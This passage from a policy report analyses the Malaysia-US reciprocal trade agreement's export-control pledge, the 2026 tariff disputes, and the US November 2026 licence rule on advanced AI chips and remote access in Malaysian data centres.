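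The government's account of its consultations has a similar weakness. MITI counts at least ten sessions with policymakers from May 2025 onwards, including a meeting on 28 July with parliament's select committee on international relations and trade. Yet after the signing, Wong Chen, who chaired that committee, called a hearing for 12 November so that the ministry could explain the agreement. He hoped for a compromise on clauses that looked threatening "on surface reading". It seems unlikely that the committee had reviewed the final text.

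Wong also said that Malaysia had 60 days to object before the agreement took effect. There was no such deadline, because the 60 days start only when the two countries exchange notices, as MITI confirmed to parliament on 4 February 2026 (Bernama 2026).

### The US ruling and "null and void"

Johari Abdul Ghani became trade minister in December 2025 and soon signalled that he wanted to renegotiate the agreement, according to Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs*. His ministry was more cautious, saying on 10 December that renegotiation was unnecessary for now because the agreement was not in force, and that Malaysia could request changes under Article 7.3 (Bernama's *No Need To Renegotiate Malaysia-US Art At This Time*).

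In January 2026 Johari told parliament that Malaysia had to "redefine certain matters, including sovereignty and national interest" before ratifying. He said earlier discussions had centred on economics and had not clearly defined these terms (The Star, *ART trade deal still under review*, 2026). This was a significant concession to the critics, because MITI had been relying on national interest as a safeguard since November. Malaysia could announce its own definition when it ratified, but the US would not have to accept it.

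On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. President Trump had imposed the "reciprocal" tariffs under that act, so Malaysia's 19% rate lost its legal basis. The court did not rule on the agreement with Malaysia, and Article 5.2 does not depend on the act. Fulcrum reports that US officials were confident that the bilateral deals would remain valid. The US turned to a 10% tariff under a different law, as Griffith University notes, and opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign trade practices.

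Three days after the ruling, four PKR MPs asked the government to suspend ratification (Free Malaysia Today, *4 PKR MPs urge govt to suspend US trade deal ratification*, 2026). In mid-March, Johari said of the agreement, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there, it's null and void" (The Star, *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026).

The ministry walked the statement back within a day, according to a letter in the same newspaper, *When trade deals turn to dust* (2026). On 17 March the cabinet's spokesman, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters that Johari would continue to engage with Washington (Malay Mail). Johari said that day that the US had sent no official word on the agreement's status (The Star, *Johari*, 2026). Eight PKR MPs wanted to know whether Malaysia had written to the US to cancel the deal, because they feared that a future American administration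 might interpret the agreement in its own way.

Malaysia apparently had not given written notice of withdrawal. A US official told The Diplomat that Washington had received no notice and expected Malaysia to keep its commitments. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) also found that neither side had produced a written termination. Griffith University's description of Malaysia as the first country in the region to "formally walk away" therefore overstates what Malaysia did.

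Malaysia could escape the agreement by declining to ratify it, even if the agreement was not void. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party. It does not have to carry the treaty out before ratifying it. Malaysia would have a weak legal case if, for example, it passed a law forbidding its officials to cooperate on US export controls, but it does not have to align with those controls yet. If the government had stood by Johari's statement, it might have ended even this limited duty.

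### The opposition MPs' suit

On 19 January 2026 five Perikatan Nasional MPs sued Anwar, the attorney-general and the government in the Kuala Lumpur High Court, seeking a declaration that the agreement was unconstitutional and void. In February they asked the court to refer constitutional questions to the Federal Court, Malaysia's highest. Their lawyer, S Karthigesan, said no dispute of this kind had reached the courts before, according to Free Malaysia Today's *5 PN MPs seek Federal Court reference on US-Malaysia trade deal* (2026).

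The American ruling complicated the case because the MPs were now challenging an agreement that was not in force and no longer had a tariff behind it. They took time to revise their questions but did not withdraw the case. Free Malaysia Today's *ART lawsuit to proceed despite US court declaring tariffs illegal, says lawyer* (2026) reports their reasoning that the case raises a separate constitutional question that needs a binding precedent. Part of that question concerns Article 69 of the constitution, which covers the federation's capacity to hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.

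The government applied to strike out the suit, which would end it without a full hearing. Free Malaysia Today mentioned the application in March, and The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026) reported it on 24 June. The High Court set 8 October to hear both the application and the MPs' request for a referral. It is unclear whether the hearing went ahead or how the court ruled.

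### No notice from either side

Neither government is known to have given the written notice that would start the 60-day period. On 23 June 2026, Johari told parliament that neither side had ratified the agreement. Malaysia's trade with the US nevertheless grew by 10.1% in the first four months of the year, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

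On 15 July Johari promised a proper assessment and consultation with MPs before any decision on ratification (The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026)). The promise was political, since Malaysia's cabinet can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament. Parliament needs to act only where carrying out the treaty requires legislation.

### The 19% ceiling

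The US found new grounds for tariffs in its Section 301 investigations, and on 24 July 2026 it imposed a 10% duty on Malaysian goods over forced labour. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that this rate, the lower of the two, depended on forced-labour reforms that Malaysia had promised. The agreement includes such a promise, a ban on imports made with forced labour, so signing it may have helped Malaysia get the lower rate.

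On 25 November, the US Trade Representative made a larger threat, proposing a further duty of up to 18% in response to excess industrial production. It was also considering a duty of up to 25% if the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement proved unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). The final rate was due in the first quarter of 2027.

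Johari responded by invoking the agreement that he had called void in March. On 26 November, he said the overall tariff "cannot be more than 19%" (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026)). He repeated the argument in parliament on 1 December, warning that adding 18% to the existing 10% would bring the tariff to 28%. He denied that Malaysia had excess capacity and said the US was counting materials that Malaysian factories import from countries with excess capacity (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)).

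Johari's legal case is weak even apart from the lack of ratification. The 19% in the agreement was the rate of the "reciprocal" tariff, and Article 7.4 separately allows either country to add tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices. Wong Chen complained about this in October 2025, saying Malaysia expected "finality" when it signed an agreement. Johari's better argument is the political one that Malaysia was among the first countries to sign and should get some credit for it.

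That argument makes it harder for Malaysia to reject the alignment pledge, because it is asking to benefit from the same unratified text. The US has tied a possible 25% duty to Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, which gives Malaysia a reason to honour them before they are binding. It is unclear whether the US counts export controls among those commitments when it sets the rate.

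## The US licence rule of November 2026 and Malaysia's response

On 30 October 2025, four days after the signing of the trade agreement, the Republican senator Tom Cotton wrote to the US commerce secretary about chip smuggling through Malaysia. He called Malaysia a "high-risk transshipment point" but credited its officials with starting to crack down, citing the permit rule of July 2025 (Office of Senator Cotton, 2025). He did not mention the agreement.

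Cotton wanted the Commerce Department to help Malaysia find out who owns its new data-centre companies and whether the Chinese Communist Party is involved in them. He also suggested that chips bound for Malaysia carry software or firmware that makes diversion harder, and that those shipments get priority at customs. Malaysia had promised little of this in Article 5.2, where it agreed only to "explore" investment screening. When the US acted a year later, it relied mostly on licences.

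### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

On 31 May 2026, BIS first confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). This requirement dated from November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule had later folded it, for the most powerful chips, into a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Under the guidance, a Kuala Lumpur subsidiary of a Beijing company still needed an American licence to take delivery of an H100.

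The guidance did not stop the subsidiary from renting one. BIS had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The guidance also allowed bona fide data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

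### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

The US and Singapore are both investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud computing company and Nvidia customer. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, is a tenant in Malaysian data centres.

Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix changed within about a week. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had made a formal request. Two days later, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he said he could not see which law Malaysia would use to investigate the company if it was buying chips for its own use in data centres. This was a fair description of Malaysian law, which requires no permit to import chips or rent them out.

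On 13 November MITI denied that it had cleared Megaspeed or its subsidiary. Teoh reports that MITI described its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant as routine monitoring. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously.

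On 24 November the US put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist, as the press usually calls the Entity List. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) names the three listed under Malaysia as Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd, MSFusion Sdn Bhd and PT Megaspeed International. The US cited a "significant risk" that the entities were involved in diverting advanced hardware to unauthorised users or uses. Showing such a risk requires much less evidence than proving that chips reached China, and outsiders would find the evidence hard to judge. Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from the US in their own 2025 investigation, and Johari said on 18 November that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants.

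A suspended BIS rule would extend Entity List restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed parties. The rule was due to take effect again on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed this until 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension end then, firms at least half owned by the seven entities would face the same restrictions without BIS having to name them.

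### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released its interim final rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around restrictions on physical shipments. The rule's text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), follows an executive order in using the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, but it concerns the same AI chips.

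Anyone who sends advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". The requirement also applies to transfers within those countries.

Buyers headquartered in the US, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from the licence requirement if someone reports the transactions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), whoever ships or transfers the chips must report. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes instead that the American companies file monthly reports. The draft that Bloomberg described in July 2025 would also have given temporary relief to companies from a few dozen friendly countries. The final exemption covers only American companies, so a Japanese operator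 in Johor needs a licence but Microsoft does not.

The second main control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

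"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the same measure Malaysia uses in its permit rule. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so it takes roughly 760 H100s, or about 2,400 of the older A100s, to reach the threshold. The Chinese company whose engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 had rented about 300 servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 2,400 chips, which would be about at the threshold if they were A100s and more than three times the threshold if they were H100s.

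BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between them. The control also applies when an operator changes tenants after the chips have arrived, even if it had no part in the original purchase. Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show users of shopping sites and social media.

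BIS calls this control "a logical extension of existing controls". That is hard to reconcile with its 2009 opinion, although Wiley thinks the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's current claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements are contestable. Malaysian operators that took Chinese tenants relying on the old position have an interest in that dispute.

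Chip designers in Malaysia face a further restriction. Factories that make or package advanced logic chips must presume that the chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can prove otherwise. BIS now accepts fewer ways of proving otherwise when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips, as Malaysia now does.

BIS also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider responding with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. Foreign companies and persons involved in evasion could face Entity List designations and temporary export bans.

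### Three buyers in Johor

Suppose three companies in Johor each order 1,000 H100s, giving each order a combined score of about 15.8 million. None is Chinese-owned or on the Entity List, and none plans to move the chips out of Malaysia.

| Buyer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company with no Chinese clients | No licence in practice | No licence, if the transaction is reported |
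| Malaysian operator with local clients | No licence in practice | Licence, because the chips are going to Malaysia |
| Malaysian operator renting all 1,000 chips to a Chinese company | No licence in practice | Licence, because of both the destination and the tenant |

The American company is exempt only from the licence requirement for the five countries, so it would lose its advantage if it rented all its chips to a Chinese AI developer.

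The operator with local clients has not changed what it does, but it must now wait for US approval before it can expand. It can keep running the chips it already has.

The operator with the Chinese tenant has more ways to adjust. The data-centre control would not apply if the operator rented out only 700 of the chips, which would make the score about 11.1 million, or if the tenant used the chips only to recommend videos. Either way, the operator would still need a licence to bring new chips into Malaysia.

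None of the three needs a Malaysian strategic trade permit, since the chips stay where they are.

### Malaysia's response

Malaysia began to respond before the US published the rule. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies planning to build one would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of graphics processors they were bringing in. This would partly make up for the lack of an import permit. The next day MITI said it was checking with Customs for illegal re-exports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country.

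On 18 November Johari said that data centres should comply with the American rule and it would give investors "clear direction". He also wanted the US to clarify the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia would notify all 117 approved data-centre projects, some still under construction, once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. He wanted to see names and shipping manifests before accusing anyone of re-exports.

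After the US blacklisted Megaspeed, MITI had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority tell data centres not to host the seven entities, lease space to them or provide them with services. This went further than the cooperation on listed parties that Malaysia had promised in Article 5.2. It is unclear what penalty, if any, an operator would face for ignoring the notice, but few are likely to ignore it because they need American chips.

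On 1 December Johari asked the US for the names of Nvidia's customers in Malaysia. Anwar told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept an American condition allowing US companies to export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the US. He would not agree to anything that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

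BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the condition that Anwar described, that American companies must send their Malaysian-made chips to the US. The summary covers chips going to Malaysia, who may use them in data centres, and the checks that chip factories must make. Anwar said that the condition was "subject to the existing agreements" but did not say which ones, and its source is unclear.

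By 6 December Anwar was calling the American restrictions "quite worrying", though under control, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He told Johari and the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, to ask chipmakers about the impact, which could reach tens of thousands of workers, and said that Malaysia was still negotiating with the US. He had also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and hoped that a common ASEAN position would strengthen Malaysia's case, as The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, includes four of the five countries that now need licences.

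### Financing and investment

Lenders had become cautious before the rule came out. Bankers told Teoh in mid-November that about half the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. YTL Power, whose parent company is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost RM5.5 billion that week, about an eighth of its market value, as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

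Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. It approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35.2% of all approved investment, according to Mustaffa. Teoh gives RM95.8 billion for the first half of the year. If the two figures count the same things, approvals fell to about RM28 billion in the third quarter, from an average of RM48 billion in the first two. The November rule cannot explain that drop, and a few large projects may change quarterly approvals a good deal.

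Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects with mainly Chinese customers, or no clear way to comply with the US rules, to have trouble raising money. A source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators there had reserved large amounts of electricity, half of it for Chinese clients.

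These are industry guesses made within days of the rule. Data centres that mostly serve social media and online shopping may lose less, partly because of the recommender exemption. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns, so it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to the licences.

### What Article 5.2 would add

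If the agreement were in force, Malaysia would probably have to check exports and domestic transfers of AI chips against the November 2026 rule. Even if Article 5.2 covered only the US controls that existed at signature, the annex follows the US rules as they change. To police transfers between Malaysian companies, Malaysia would probably also need to track imports, which the annex does not clearly require.

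Following US policy would sometimes mean loosening controls. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An exporter in Malaysia who obtained one of those licences could ship the chips to China and still comply with the annex.

Remote access would be a bigger problem for Malaysia. The country's permit rule does not cover it, so Malaysia would probably need new legislation to align with the data-centre control. Johari's proposed law could include the necessary provisions. The argument that an operator undermines US controls by renting chips to a Chinese company was weak when Malaysia signed, but it is much stronger now that the US restricts such rentals.

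Anwar's position of 1 December could also conflict with the pledge. If a Chinese company made AI chips in Malaysia for the Chinese market, those chips might replace the Nvidia chips that US rules keep out of China, which is close to what "backfill" means. Malaysia could answer that a Chinese-owned factory is not a Malaysian company under Article 5.2, but the US would have reason to disagree if the owner had registered it in Malaysia.

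The pledge does not appear to have won Malaysia easier treatment. Article 5.2 lets the US reward Malaysia's cooperation, yet BIS put Malaysia under the same licence requirement as the other four countries. The exemption depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, so a Malaysian operator cannot qualify, however well its government cooperates.

The US drafted a licence rule for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, then waited 16 months to issue it. Because both countries had the same wait, the delay probably had more to do with Washington than with anything Malaysia signed. Malaysia may still benefit from the pledge if BIS considers its cooperation when deciding on individual licences. It was too early to tell on 6 December, when the rule had been in force for 17 days.
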